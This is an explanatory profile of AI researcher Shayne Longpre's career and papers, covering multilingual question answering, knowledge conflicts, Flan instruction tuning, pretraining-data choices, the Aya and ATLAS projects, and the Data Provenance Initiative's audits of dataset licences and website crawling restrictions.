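# Shayne Longpre: career and research from Stanford and Apple to the MIT Media Lab and Anthropic

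## Stanford, Salesforce and Apple: research on answering questions, 2012–2021

Shayne Longpre is an artificial intelligence researcher who studies the data used to train AI systems. He founded the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits this data, and in 2024 he led an open letter asking AI companies to protect outside researchers who test their products. *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* have covered his work, which concerns whose writing AI companies may use and who may check their products.

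Most of the dates in this outline come from Longpre's own curriculum vitae:

- 2012–2018: Stanford University, BA in economics and MS in computer science
- 2016: Salesforce Research, deep learning intern
- 2016–2017: Stanford Natural Language Processing Group, research assistant
- 2018–2021: Apple, applied machine learning scientist
- 2021–2026: MIT Media Lab, doctorate
- 2022: Google Brain, student researcher
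- 2023 onward: Data Provenance Initiative, founder and lead
- 2023–2024: Cohere For AI, co-lead of the multilingual Aya project
- 2024–2025: Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, student researcher
- 2026: Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models

The MIT Media Lab (2026) describes Longpre as a recent PhD graduate, though some biographies still online, including one he wrote for Stanford Law School, call him a PhD candidate.

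### Language models and question answering

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Training gradually adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it learns. The models in this section have between a few hundred thousand and 11 billion parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns from a broad collection of text by predicting words and correcting its errors. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a few thousand questions with their answers.

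Open-domain question answering is the task of answering factual questions without being given a passage that contains the answer. Systems of the period usually combined a retriever, which searched a collection such as Wikipedia for relevant passages, with a reader, typically a fine-tuned language model, which produced an answer from them. An extractive reader copies its answer from a passage, while a generative reader generates new text. A generative model can also answer from its parameters alone, without retrieval.

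### Stanford and Salesforce

At Stanford, Longpre did research with Chris Manning, a professor of natural language processing (the branch of computer science that deals with human language), and Danqi Chen, lead author of a 2017 paper credited in later work for the retrieve-and-read design. In 2017 he was a teaching assistant for two graduate deep learning courses, one on language and one on computer vision.

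Longpre interned at Salesforce in 2016, two years before he joined Apple. Richard Socher and Caiming Xiong supervised him, and the three wrote a paper with Sabeek Pradhan of Stanford on long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), then a standard tool for processing text. An LSTM reads one word at a time and carries forward two sets of numbers, one that changes completely at every word and one that keeps part of its earlier contents. By the end of a long text, the network has still often lost information from near the beginning.

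Longpre, Pradhan and colleagues (2016), in *A Way out of the Odyssey*, combined three additions to the basic design:

- **Monte Carlo averaging.** Engineers often train networks with dropout, which switches off random parts so that the network does not lean too heavily on any of them. They normally turn dropout off for testing. The paper left it on, ran each test example 60 times with different parts missing, and took a majority vote.
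- **Embed average pooling.** The system averages the numerical representations of all the words in a text and joins the result to the LSTM's output, so that early words reach the final decision directly.
- **Residual connections.** Each layer's input is added to its output before passing on, a technique from image recognition that makes deeper networks easier to train.

The test was to judge the sentiment of film reviews. On short sentences with five possible grades, accuracy rose from 46.4% for a basic LSTM to 52.2%. On long IMDB reviews, graded only as positive or negative, it rose from 85.3% to 90.1%. Much of the gain came from older techniques, since a larger network that read the text in both directions reached 50.9% and 88.9% without the additions. The additions helped more in a network that read in only one direction, which scored 51.6% on the short sentences, more than the plain two-directional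 network, and trained faster.

Pooling was expected to help most on long reviews, where an LSTM loses the most information, but it did not help significantly more there than on short sentences. The best rival systems also scored slightly higher on both tests. But the paper's aim was to provide a dependable baseline, a simple system against which other researchers could measure their own ideas. Longpre later spent a good deal of time at Apple on measurement.

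### Apple and MKQA

Longpre joined Apple in 2018 and worked on its Siri and Information Intelligence team, where Chris DuBois advised his research. According to an author's note at Competition Policy International, an antitrust publisher, he worked at Apple on open-domain, conversational and multilingual question answering, as well as model compression and evaluation. A voice assistant like Siri has to answer in many languages, and in 2020 it was hard to tell how well any system did this.

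Several multilingual tests existed, but their scores were difficult to compare across languages. TyDi, one of the best known, used different questions collected from speakers of each language. The questions were natural, but the share answerable from its passages ranged from 22% in Korean to 69% in Arabic, so a low Korean score might be due to the model or just to the questions. MLQA and XQuAD used the same questions in every language, but they defined a correct answer as a specific stretch of a given passage. This made them poorly suited to systems that searched elsewhere, consulted a database or wrote their own answers. Translated passages also tend to keep traces of English phrasing, which can make the task artificially easy.

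Longpre, Lu and Daiber (2020) built a test, *MKQA* (Multilingual Knowledge Questions and Answers), to avoid both problems. They took 10,000 English questions from Natural Questions, a Google dataset of queries from real users, and discarded the answers that came with them. Five annotators then independently searched the web for each question and recorded what kind of answer it had: a date or number, an entity (a person, place or thing), yes or no, a short phrase, a long explanation, or none.

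The next step made the answers independent of any one language. Wikidata is a public database that gives every entity an identifying number and lists its names in many languages. Software proposed up to ten Wikidata entries for an answer, and three graders picked the right one. An answer entered the dataset if at least two of the five annotators had given it; otherwise one of the paper's authors decided. For "who produces the most pistachios in the world", the answer is entry Q794, which is Iran, so a German system can correctly reply "Islamische Republik Iran" and a French one "Perse". Templates supplied the dates in each language, and professional translators translated answers for which Wikidata had no name.

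Translators also put the questions into 25 more languages and dialects, with about 16 people working on each. They were native speakers living in the relevant region, and Apple paid them by the hour instead of by the question. The finished set has 260,000 question-answer pairs in 26 languages, while the earlier tests that the paper compares cover at most 11. About 91% of the world's people live in a country where at least one of the 26 is an official language.

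To assess the translations, graders checked a little over 1% of the data. They accepted 99% of the German and Spanish questions and 92% of those in simplified Chinese. Acceptance rates for the answers ranged from 89% in Chinese to 97% in English. Cultural differences caused the most problems. For example, the television show *Man v. Food* has eight seasons in English but five in its German version. Such mismatches arise because MKQA uses the same questions in every language. It measures how well a system answers an English speaker's questions in Korean, which is not quite the same as how well it serves Koreans. The paper acknowledges that tests built from native speakers' questions are more natural and culturally authentic.

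The paper then scored a range of existing systems using F1, which measures the overlap in words between a system's answer and an accepted one. A perfect score is 100. About 32% of the questions have no short answer, so a program that always replies "no answer" scores 32.4.

| System | English F1 | Average F1 over all languages |
|---|---|---|
| Always replies "no answer" | 32.4 | 32.4 |
| Searches Wikipedia in the question's own language* | 35.0 | 34.1 |
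| Translates into English, searches, translates back | 45.2 | 36.8 |
| mT5, a generative model, from memory alone | 43.8 | 35.0 |
| mT5 with the English passage from Natural Questions | 47.6 | 38.5 |
| XLM-R, an extractive model, with that passage and training on translated questions | 52.3 | 46.0 |

*Leaves out five languages that the search software did not support.

The bottom two rows overstate how well the systems perform, because those systems were given a passage that human annotators had already worked with and didn't have to search for one. Without that help, no system averaged five points above the program that never answers. In Korean and Arabic, the best score of any system was only about six points above that program's.

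English was hard too, partly because the new answers were more complete. Natural Questions had no answer for how many teeth a saltwater crocodile has, because Wikipedia did not include it; MKQA's annotators found the number, 66, elsewhere. One English model scored 69.4 against the old answers and 52.1 against the new ones, partly because it had received credit under the old answers for declining to answer questions that did have answers.

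Researchers have continued to use MKQA. *Quality-Aware Translation Tagging in Multilingual RAG system* (2025) used its Korean, Finnish and Chinese questions to study systems that search for documents and translate them before answering. The study required a record of which document held each answer, which MKQA lacks, so it used only the 2,827 questions that overlap with another dataset that has one. Leaving out documents made MKQA fair to every kind of system, but it also makes the dataset awkward to use for evaluating the search step alone.

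### When memory and the passage disagree

In the table, mT5's English score without a passage is 43.8, only a few points below its score with one. Models evidently draw on a good deal of memorised knowledge when answering questions. Longpre's next major paper examined what happens when that knowledge contradicts the text the model is given.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created such contradictions automatically. The work joined Apple with the University of California, Irvine, and Longpre shared first authorship with Kartik Perisetla and Anthony Chen. Its opening example runs as follows:

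1. The question is "Who did US fight in world war 1?", and the passage reports that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. The model answers "Germany".
2. Software replaces every "Germany" in the passage with "Taiwan" and leaves the rest alone.
3. The model gets the same question with the altered passage. If it answers "Taiwan", it is reading. If it answers "Germany", it is relying on memory.

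"Germany" is the true answer. The swap tests whether the model answers from the passage or from memory, which matters when the passage is right and the memory is out of date, for example after an election.

The test counts only questions that the model answered correctly before the swap. Its main measure is the memorization ratio:

M = p(original) / (p(original) + p(substitute))

Here p(original) is the share of cases in which the model gives the old answer, and p(substitute) is the share in which it gives the new one. If a model gives the old name in 20 of 100 cases, the new name in 50 and something else in 30, its ratio is 20/70, or about 29%.

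The main experiments used T5, a generative model from Google, fine-tuned on either Natural Questions or NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories. The version trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and gave the original in up to 20% of cases. The NewsQA version gave the original in up to 75% of cases. Often the model gave neither answer, perhaps because the conflict disrupted its output. Some of those failures may be due to the method, since automatic swaps produce some odd sentences. Human checkers found the right answer in 82% of the swapped passages, compared with 91% of the originals.

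Larger models relied more on memory. As T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% when the question or its answer had appeared in training. Poor search during training also increased reliance on memory, because a reader that repeatedly receives passages without the answer learns to memorise answers instead of using the passages. Extractive readers, which can only copy from the passage, almost never gave the memorised answer, but they still picked a wrong phrase at least 15% of the time.

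As a remedy, Longpre and colleagues enlarged the training set by about a quarter, adding copies of the passages that contained an answer, with the answers swapped. The memorization ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on unaltered questions whose answers were new to the model rose from 32.9% to 40.0%, and on NewsQA from 21.4% to 25.8%. Accuracy on the training questions dropped from 70.9% to 64.9%, as would be expected if the model had been answering some of them from memory.

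Teaching a model to believe whatever it reads might well weaken the resistance it sometimes shows to planted misinformation. Another of the paper's experiments tested swapped-in answers of the wrong kind. When a name replaced a date or number, the model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions whose answers it had met in training. It accepted an answer of the wrong kind more readily when the original was a name, and it seldom fell back on memory for answers it had not met in training. Later work found models relying too heavily on the text. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, recount that Chen and colleagues extended the swapping method to several passages at once in 2022. When some passages were altered so that they no longer supported an answer, the models largely missed the change and still took a likely-looking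 name from the text.

Researchers still study the question, although the models Longpre tested have been superseded. Recent work citing the 2021 paper includes *CC-VQA* (2026), which deals with conflicts in answering questions about images, and *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026).

### Articles on antitrust

While at Apple, Longpre also returned to economics, the subject of his first degree. With the economist Cristian Santesteban he wrote "How Big Data Confers Market Power to Big Tech", which *The Antitrust Bulletin* published in 2020, and "Invigorating Competition in Social Networking", which Competition Policy International published in 2021. The second article's subtitle gives the remedy as interoperability, which means letting people on one social network communicate with people on another. Both articles are early signs of an interest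 in policy that hardly appears in his computer science papers of the time. A later biography for Imagination in Action, which runs AI events, lists the role of antitrust and law in regulating new technologies among his interests.

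## Training models to follow instructions: Google Brain, Flan and multilingual models, 2022–2025

Longpre left Apple in 2021 to begin a doctorate at MIT, during which he worked twice at Google as a student researcher. In 2022 he was at Google Brain, one of the company's AI research groups. He lists Jason Wei, Barret Zoph, Denny Zhou and Adam Roberts as his advisers there. In 2024 and 2025 he worked with Sayna Ebrahimi at Google Cloud and Google DeepMind. At Google he worked mainly on how to train models, whereas much of his research at Apple had been on measuring how well existing models answered questions.

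### Instruction tuning

A language model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may produce another question, because lists of questions are common on the web. Instruction tuning fine-tunes the model on many tasks written as instructions with answers, so that it also learns to follow instructions for tasks it wasn't trained on.

Much of the material comes from older research datasets, which have to be rewritten first. An invented item from a dataset on logical inference shows how this works:

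1. The original item consists of two sentences and a number. The sentences are "The library closes at five on Sundays" and "You can borrow a book there at seven on Sunday evening". The number is 2, the dataset's code for a contradiction.
2. A researcher writes a template with gaps for the two sentences, such as "Suppose that A. Can it also be true that B? Answer yes or no."
3. Software inserts the sentences and turns the 2 into the word "No".
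4. The model receives the instruction and predicts an answer, and training adjusts its parameters to make "No" more likely.

Researchers usually write several templates for each dataset so that the model does not learn to associate the task with only one wording. The example above is a zero-shot prompt, which contains only an instruction. A few-shot prompt puts a few solved items before the new one. With a chain-of-thought prompt, the model has to give its reasoning as well as the answer. In this example, the reasoning is that the library has been shut for two hours.

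### The Flan papers

Google researchers published FLAN, an early instruction tuning collection, in 2021. Longpre worked on a later version, Flan 2022, which merged the original with two other public collections and added dialogue, programming and reasoning tasks, for a total of 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples. *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* introduced Flan 2022 in October 2022. The paper has more than thirty authors, and Longpre's curriculum vitae marks the first three, Hyung Won Chung, Le Hou and Longpre, as joint first authors. In *A New Open Source Flan 20B with UL2* (2023), co-author Yi Tay also names these three and Wei among the project's leaders.

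The team applied the collection to two families of Google models: T5, which Longpre had used in his Apple research, and PaLM, whose largest version has 540 billion parameters. In a Google blog post, Longpre and Roberts (2023) report significant improvements over the original PaLM. Google did not release Flan-PaLM, but it released Flan-T5 under a licence that lets anyone use it. Tay gives the Flan-T5 sizes as 200 million to 11 billion parameters. According to Longpre's curriculum vitae, the work has been downloaded more than four million times.

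Flan 2022 combined several techniques, so its success did not show which of them mattered. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, took the recipe apart. They fine-tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 model again and again, leaving out one ingredient each time:

- few-shot prompts, which the full recipe mixes with zero-shot ones
- chain-of-thought data
- input inversion, which swaps questions and answers. In the library example, the model would receive the first sentence and the word "No", and have to write a second sentence that contradicts the first.
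- balancing, which gives more weight to the more useful sources

The tests covered eight datasets used in training, five sets of problems that require step-by-step reasoning, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that the researchers had kept out of the training data. The table gives accuracy in percent. The first two columns of scores are for zero-shot prompts.

| Training recipe | Familiar tasks | Step-by-step problems | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot |
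|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Flan 2022 | 73.8 | 35.8 | 50.3 | 52.4 |
| Without few-shot prompts | 72.5 | 38.9 | 47.3 | 38.7 |
| Without chain-of-thought data | 73.3 | 28.8 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| Without input inversion | 73.8 | 32.2 | 41.7 | 41.2 |
| Without balancing | 71.2 | 32.3 | 45.4 | 45.8 |
| FLAN 2021 instead | 68.4 | 24.6 | 41.4 | 34.8 |

Input inversion made no difference on familiar tasks but raised zero-shot MMLU scores by about nine points. It also takes little extra work, since it creates new kinds of tasks from data researchers already have.

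The team had expected a trade-off between few-shot and zero-shot prompts, but adding few-shot prompts to the training improved few-shot results and also raised the zero-shot MMLU score by three points. In a separate experiment, making just 5% of the training prompts few-shot markedly improved zero-shot results. However, the model trained without few-shot prompts did better on zero-shot step-by-step problems, as the table shows. The first version of the paper called mixed training "stronger" in all settings, and the version published at the ICML conference changed this to "equivalent or stronger".

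To balance the sources, the researchers gave each one equal weight and then removed one at a time. Without the chain-of-thought sets, for example, the score on step-by-step problems fell from 41.4% to 29.1%. These tests narrowed the choice of weights, and the team settled the rest by what they call practitioner's intuition.

They also varied the number of tasks from 8 to more than 1,800. Scores on familiar tasks peaked at around 200 tasks and then slipped, while MMLU scores kept rising in all but the smallest model. Each doubling of the number of tasks brought a roughly similar gain.

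The finished 3-billion-parameter model scored 50.3% on zero-shot MMLU and 52.4% on few-shot, compared with 49.1% and 47.1% for OPT-IML-Max, a Meta model 58 times its size. About 94% of the tasks used for Meta's model were also in Flan, so a wider range of tasks is unlikely to explain the result. But the two models also differed in architecture and pretraining, so this comparison is a weaker test of the recipe than the table above.

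Longpre and colleagues also recommended Flan-T5 to people who needed a model for only one task. In their experiments, it learned faster than plain T5 when fine-tuned on a single task and usually reached higher accuracy.

### What came after Flan

Current models score far higher on MMLU. Flan's main weakness was its source material. As Tay pointed out, the tasks were mostly academic ones with short answers, whereas a chatbot has to write long replies to open-ended requests.

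Developers have since added other methods. One is training on human feedback, which OpenAI had already used for its InstructGPT model. People compare a model's replies, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Another is having strong models write new instructions and answers, which is much cheaper than paying people to write them. Longpre and colleagues expected both methods to build on instruction tuning, and they mostly have. Developers still fine-tune models on instructions with answers, but they rely much less on templates filled from academic datasets.

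Training in step-by-step reasoning has changed more. Flan's models learned it by imitating written explanations. In 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is rewarded for the successful ones. Wei, Longpre's former adviser, worked on o1.

Longpre co-authored two more papers on instruction tuning in 2023, one applying it to computer code and the other to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each input.

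### Choosing the text for pretraining

While at Google, Longpre also studied the choice of pretraining text. Developers have to decide how recent this text should be, what to filter out and which sources to include. In 2023 they rarely explained these choices publicly, and many made them out of habit. Testing the alternatives properly was expensive because each one meant pretraining another model from scratch.

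For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They changed one property of the data at a time, then fine-tuned and tested the models the same way. They used text from two public English datasets, C4 (a cleaned-up copy of part of the web) and the Pile (a combination of 22 sources).

To test the effect of the data's age, the team built versions of C4 that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and tested the models on news, tweets and scientific papers from known years. Each year between the pretraining text and the test lowered scores by about 0.4 points on average. A year's gap between the fine-tuning data and the test lowered them by more, about 2.8 points. Fine-tuning is easy to repeat with newer data, but doing so did not make up for old pretraining text. Models pretrained on text up to 2022 also did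 worse than those with older text on tests from the Obama years, so a comparison between an old model and a new one depends partly on the date of the test.

The quality filter, a program Google had used for PaLM, favours text resembling Wikipedia and books. Discarding the 9% of C4 that it rated lowest improved question answering by 2.5% on average. Even after the team discarded more than half of the dataset, the model did slightly better than one trained on all of it. However, results on questions about books got worse, and the researchers could not explain why.

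The researchers also filtered out toxic text using Perspective, a Google tool that rates how likely a text is to contain insults, threats or obscenity. Models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic language but were the worst at recognising toxic language, which is a problem for anyone building a tool to moderate online comments. The strictest filter removed 39% of C4 and lowered question-answering results by 2.7%, though some of that loss may come from having less text. When the researchers instead removed the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity ratings, the model was best at recognising toxic language, and question answering improved by 1.7%.

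Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should generally keep toxic text in pretraining data and curb toxic output later, for instance through instruction tuning. This advice is sound only if the later training works reliably. They did not test that themselves but relied on other researchers' results.

Choosing which sources to include involved a similar trade-off. Removing general web pages from the Pile lowered question-answering results by 4.8%, and removing books, which make up only 7% of the collection, lowered them by 2.7%. But both sources also contained the most toxic text. Removing academic papers barely changed the average.

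Because of the cost, the team trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Perspective also mislabels some harmless text, and "toxic" here means only a high Perspective rating. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at NAACL 2024, a language technology conference.

### BLOOM and Aya

The *Pretrainer's Guide* covered only English, but Longpre also worked on two large open projects that covered other languages, an interest that began with the MKQA test at Apple.

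In 2022 Longpre volunteered in BigScience, an international collaboration that built a large language model in public. He contributed to ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte collection of text in many languages, and to BLOOM, the 176-billion-parameter model trained on it. About 71% of BLOOM's training data was neither English nor computer code, compared with 7% for OpenAI's GPT-3, according to the *Pretrainer's Guide*. The ROOTS paper had 52 authors and the BLOOM paper had 128, according to his curriculum vitae. *BLOOM* (2022) also lists Roberts and Chung, his colleagues on Flan, as contributors to the model's architecture.

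Longpre had a larger role in Aya, a project of Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI company Cohere. He co-led the project in 2023 and 2024, with Sara Hooker as his adviser. It aimed to extend instruction tuning to languages where it had rarely been used. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting 13-billion-parameter model, which follows instructions in 101 languages. Longpre is a co-author of the paper but not a first author.

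Over about a year, 2,997 people from 110 countries wrote or corrected 204,000 instructions and answers in 65 languages. These made up only about 0.1% of the 203 million examples in the final training mix. Most of the rest came from machine translations and from existing datasets put into templates. Reviewers checked the largest set of templates by hand and threw out half of the English ones, often because the answers were very short or the template nearly repeated another. The mix also included part of the Flan Collection, and the team used licence records from Longpre's Data Provenance Initiative to choose datasets that allowed commercial use.

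For comparison, the researchers trained a version of mT0, an earlier multilingual model, on the same 101 languages. Aya scored about 12–13% higher on automatic tests, and human judges in seven languages preferred its answers 75% of the time. In 2024, the paper won a Best Paper Award at ACL, another major language conference.

### ATLAS

Aya started from a pretrained model that already covered 101 languages. Developers who pretrain such a model have to decide how large to make it and how much text to use in each language. They usually rely on a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training text. They can fit the formula to small models and use it to plan a large one. Nearly all the published scaling laws were for English.

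At Google, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments to produce a law for many languages. The models had between 10 million and 8 billion parameters, the training text covered more than 400 languages, and the tests covered 48. The law has the same basic form as earlier ones:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain however large both became, and the researchers estimate the other values from the experiments. What is new is the way ATLAS counts D for a particular language, such as Catalan:

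D = Catalan text + Σ(τ × text in each related language) + τ_other × all remaining text

The researchers also estimate each weight τ from the experiments. It measures how much a word of Spanish, for instance, helps a model learn Catalan. The formula also discounts repeated text, because a model learns less from a passage with each repetition. This matters for languages such as Swahili, where training soon uses up the available text.

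The researchers tested the law on language mixtures they had not used to fit it, and it explained 82% of the variation in error, compared with 70% for the best earlier multilingual law. For models trained on a single language, it was about as accurate overall as existing laws, but more accurate for the largest models.

A second part of the study estimated how much each of 38 languages helps or hinders each of the others. The team trained models on two languages in equal parts and recorded how much text these models needed to match a model trained on one. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison. On average, languages that share a script, such as the Latin alphabet, hindered each other slightly, but less than languages with different scripts did. Help was not always mutual, so Chinese might help Persian without Persian helping Chinese.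 The researchers measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest of the 1,444 from other training results.

Adding languages to a model of fixed size tends to make it worse at each of them, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality. ATLAS gives a rule for avoiding this. In a Google blog post, Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) advise developers who want to double the number of languages without losing quality to make the model 1.18 times as large and use 1.66 times as much text in total. Each language then needs only 83% as much text as before, partly because training on one language improves the model's performance in others. The computation required depends on model size multiplied by the amount of text, so it roughly doubles (1.18 × 1.66 ≈ 1.96). For four times as many languages, the figures are 1.4 times the size and 2.74 times the text.

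The rule assumes equal amounts of text in every language and, unlike the main law, does not account for repetition. It is therefore least certain for languages with little text online, which are often the ones a developer would add.

The study compared pretraining a new model with fine-tuning an existing multilingual one for developers who need only one language. With models of 2 billion parameters, fine-tuning gave better results up to 144 billion to 283 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words), depending on the language. Beyond that, pretraining from scratch did. The threshold also depends on the multilingual model, and the team tested only one kind.

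## The MIT doctorate and the Data Provenance Initiative, 2021–2026

Longpre began his doctorate in the MIT Media Lab's programme in media arts and sciences in September 2021, according to his curriculum vitae. His adviser was Alex "Sandy" Pentland, and he joined Pentland's Human Dynamics group. The Media Lab's *Congratulations to everyone graduating in 2026* lists him among the PhD graduates of the 2025–26 academic year. His thesis is *From Data to Intelligence: Shaping, Scaling, and Scrutinizing AI Systems*. According to the Media Lab's *Shayne Longpre Dissertation Defense*, his committee consisted of Pentland, Peter Henderson of Princeton University and Sara Hooker, who had advised Longpre on Aya and by then ran the company Adaption Labs.

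Longpre argues in the thesis that how people choose and govern data will shape AI more than any advance in architecture or algorithms. Part of his evidence is the research he did with Google on instruction tuning and pretraining text. Those experiments mostly compared datasets, so they show that data matters a great deal but not that it matters more than architecture. Much of the rest of the thesis comes from training data audits that he organised through the Data Provenance Initiative.

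### Founding the Initiative

By 2023, developers routinely combined hundreds of existing datasets into collections for fine-tuning, then merged those collections. Longpre's own Flan Collection contains 450 datasets by the Initiative's count. Each time someone repackaged a dataset, they could lose part of its data provenance, the record of where the data came from, who made it, and what its licence and terms allow.

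A developer without that record can unknowingly break a licence or test a model on its own training data. WizardCoder's creators licensed the programming model for commercial use even though they had trained it on output from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's terms forbid using such output to build competing models.

Longpre founded the Initiative in 2023 to reconstruct these records. Tracing a licence takes both legal and technical knowledge. One of his closest collaborators, Robert Mahari, was studying for a law degree at Harvard and a doctorate at MIT, according to Imagination in Action's *MIT Connection Science*. Anthony Chen and Kartik Perisetla, Longpre's co-authors on the knowledge conflicts paper, also joined. The advisers on later audits included Hooker, Stella Biderman of the non-profit research group EleutherAI, and Caiming Xiong, one of Longpre's supervisors at Salesforce.

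The Data Provenance Initiative has more than 50 volunteers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' short biography *Shayne Longpre*. The project received money from the Mozilla Foundation's 2024 Infrastructure Fund, which gives each recipient up to $50,000, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Data Provenance for AI receives 2024 Infrastructure Fund award*.

### Tracing a dataset

For the first audit, Longpre, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, examined 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 widely used collections. Their example of a typical dataset is SQuAD, a reading test published by Stanford researchers in 2016. Applied to SQuAD, the procedure runs as follows:

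1. An annotator reads the dataset's paper to find out who made it and where the text came from. SQuAD's creators took paragraphs from 539 popular Wikipedia articles and hired people online to write more than 100,000 questions about them. One passage defines precipitation as water that "falls under gravity", and the question asks what causes it to fall.
2. The annotator collects every licence stated for the dataset on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three sites where researchers share or list their work, as well as in the paper and in any collection that includes the dataset.
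3. The annotator looks for a licence that the creators gave to the data itself. A licence for the accompanying computer code does not count. SQuAD's creators released their data under CC BY-SA 4.0, a standard Creative Commons licence.
4. The annotator records whether the licence allows commercial use, whether users must credit the creators, and whether adapted versions must carry the same licence, a condition known as share-alike. For SQuAD, the answer is yes each time. If a dataset has several licences, the strictest answer applies.
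5. The annotator adds other facts that a company's lawyers may want to weigh, such as whether the creator is a competitor and how many people already use the dataset.

The team then compared its findings with what the three sites stated.

| Site | No licence stated | Same category as the audit | More permissive than the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
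| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

The volunteers failed to find a licence for only 31% of the datasets, so in many cases the sites had left out a licence that existed. The last column also includes omissions, because the team counted a missing licence as more permissive than a non-commercial one. Outright errors were less common but serious. Of the 432 datasets the audit classed as non-commercial or academic-only, Hugging Face listed 122 as open to commercial use. Contributors to these sites had often mistaken the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

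Developers who obeyed the licences also had a narrower choice of data. Datasets closed to commercial use covered more kinds of task, including more creative writing, and had longer answers. About 45% of them contained text written by AI models, compared with 13% of the commercially usable ones. In 2023, 61% of new datasets had non-commercial terms, up from an average of 20% in earlier years.

Part of that jump depends on the team's decision to count OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence. The terms are a contract between OpenAI and its customers, so they may not bind someone who only downloads a dataset that a customer made.

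The audit assumed that whoever granted a licence owned rights in the data, without which the licence would have no force. Many datasets carry licences written for software, with conditions on "derivative" works, and it was unclear whether a trained model is a derivative of its training data. The American doctrine of fair use permits some copying without permission, but Longpre, Mahari and colleagues thought this defence weaker for datasets made specifically to train models than for articles or art taken from the web. They describe the licence records as the best efforts of volunteers and not as legal advice.

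The team put the records online in a search tool, the Data Provenance Explorer. It lets developers select datasets by licence, language or source, leave out all data generated by OpenAI's models, and produce a list of credits for the datasets they choose. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the audit in 2024.

### Consent in Crisis

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than the web text used for pretraining, which rarely comes with a licence. Website owners can state their wishes in their terms of service or in a robots.txt file, which tells automated crawlers which pages they may collect, though compliance with the file is voluntary. Two lines in this file can ask GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data, to stay off a whole site while leaving it open to Google Search.

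In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues studied the websites behind three public collections of web text, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They took the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text to each collection, about 3,950 sites after removing overlaps. They also drew 10,000 sites at random from the 10.1 million that appear in all three. For the largest sites and 2,000 of the random ones, paid annotators recorded details such as whether a site carried news, advertisements or a paywall.

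The Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, supplied monthly copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. Software sorted both by how much they prohibited. A site counted as restricted under robots.txt if the file completely blocked at least one crawler on a list of those run by AI developers and web archives.

The share of text in the three collections that came from restricted sites rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, depending on the collection. The increase began just after OpenAI and Google introduced names that let websites block their AI crawlers specifically.

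The gap between the whole collection and its largest sources reflects who runs the sites. About half of the largest sites were news sites or periodicals, compared with 5% of the random sample, which was mostly organisations' and personal websites. Nearly 45% of the news text among the largest sources was off limits by April 2024, up from 3% a year earlier. A developer who obeyed every robots.txt file could therefore still use most of the web but would lose much of its recent, professionally edited writing. The *Pretrainer's Guide* had shown that fine-tuning does not make up for old pretraining text.

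A site counted in these figures if it blocked even one crawler, so they don't show how restricted any single company was. Among the largest C4 sources, sites that blocked OpenAI held 25.9% of the text, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic and 4.1% for Meta. To block crawlers, a website has to list each one by name, and few administrators keep up with all of them. About 4.5% of sites had blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic said it did not use, but had not blocked its actual crawler, ClaudeBot.

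Terms of service were much stricter. Between 43% and 53% of the text came from sites whose terms limited crawling or AI use, although the margins of error were wide (±30 percentage points for RefinedWeb). Most crawlers cannot read these terms, which often conflicted with the same site's robots.txt.

Neither document is a reliable record of what authors want. A forum's administrator writes its robots.txt file, but the people who post there usually own the copyright in their posts. The lack of a file doesn't amount to permission either, since most sites had written their rules before anyone asked to train AI on their pages.

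### Who loses when websites close

Longpre worries most that the new restrictions also shut out people who have nothing to do with commercial AI. Some websites now ban all crawlers instead of naming AI crawlers one by one. Others block Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies much of the web every month, because AI companies train on its copies. But more than 10,000 research articles in many fields cite Common Crawl. The Internet Archive, which runs the Wayback Machine, faces the same problem. *Consent in Crisis* would have been impossible without the Archive's copies.

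Publishers have a strong case too. Over half of the largest sites carry advertisements and about a quarter have paywalls, so they depend on visitors. If a chatbot trained on their articles answers readers' questions instead, they lose the income that pays for the articles. Several AI developers have also been accused of ignoring robots.txt.

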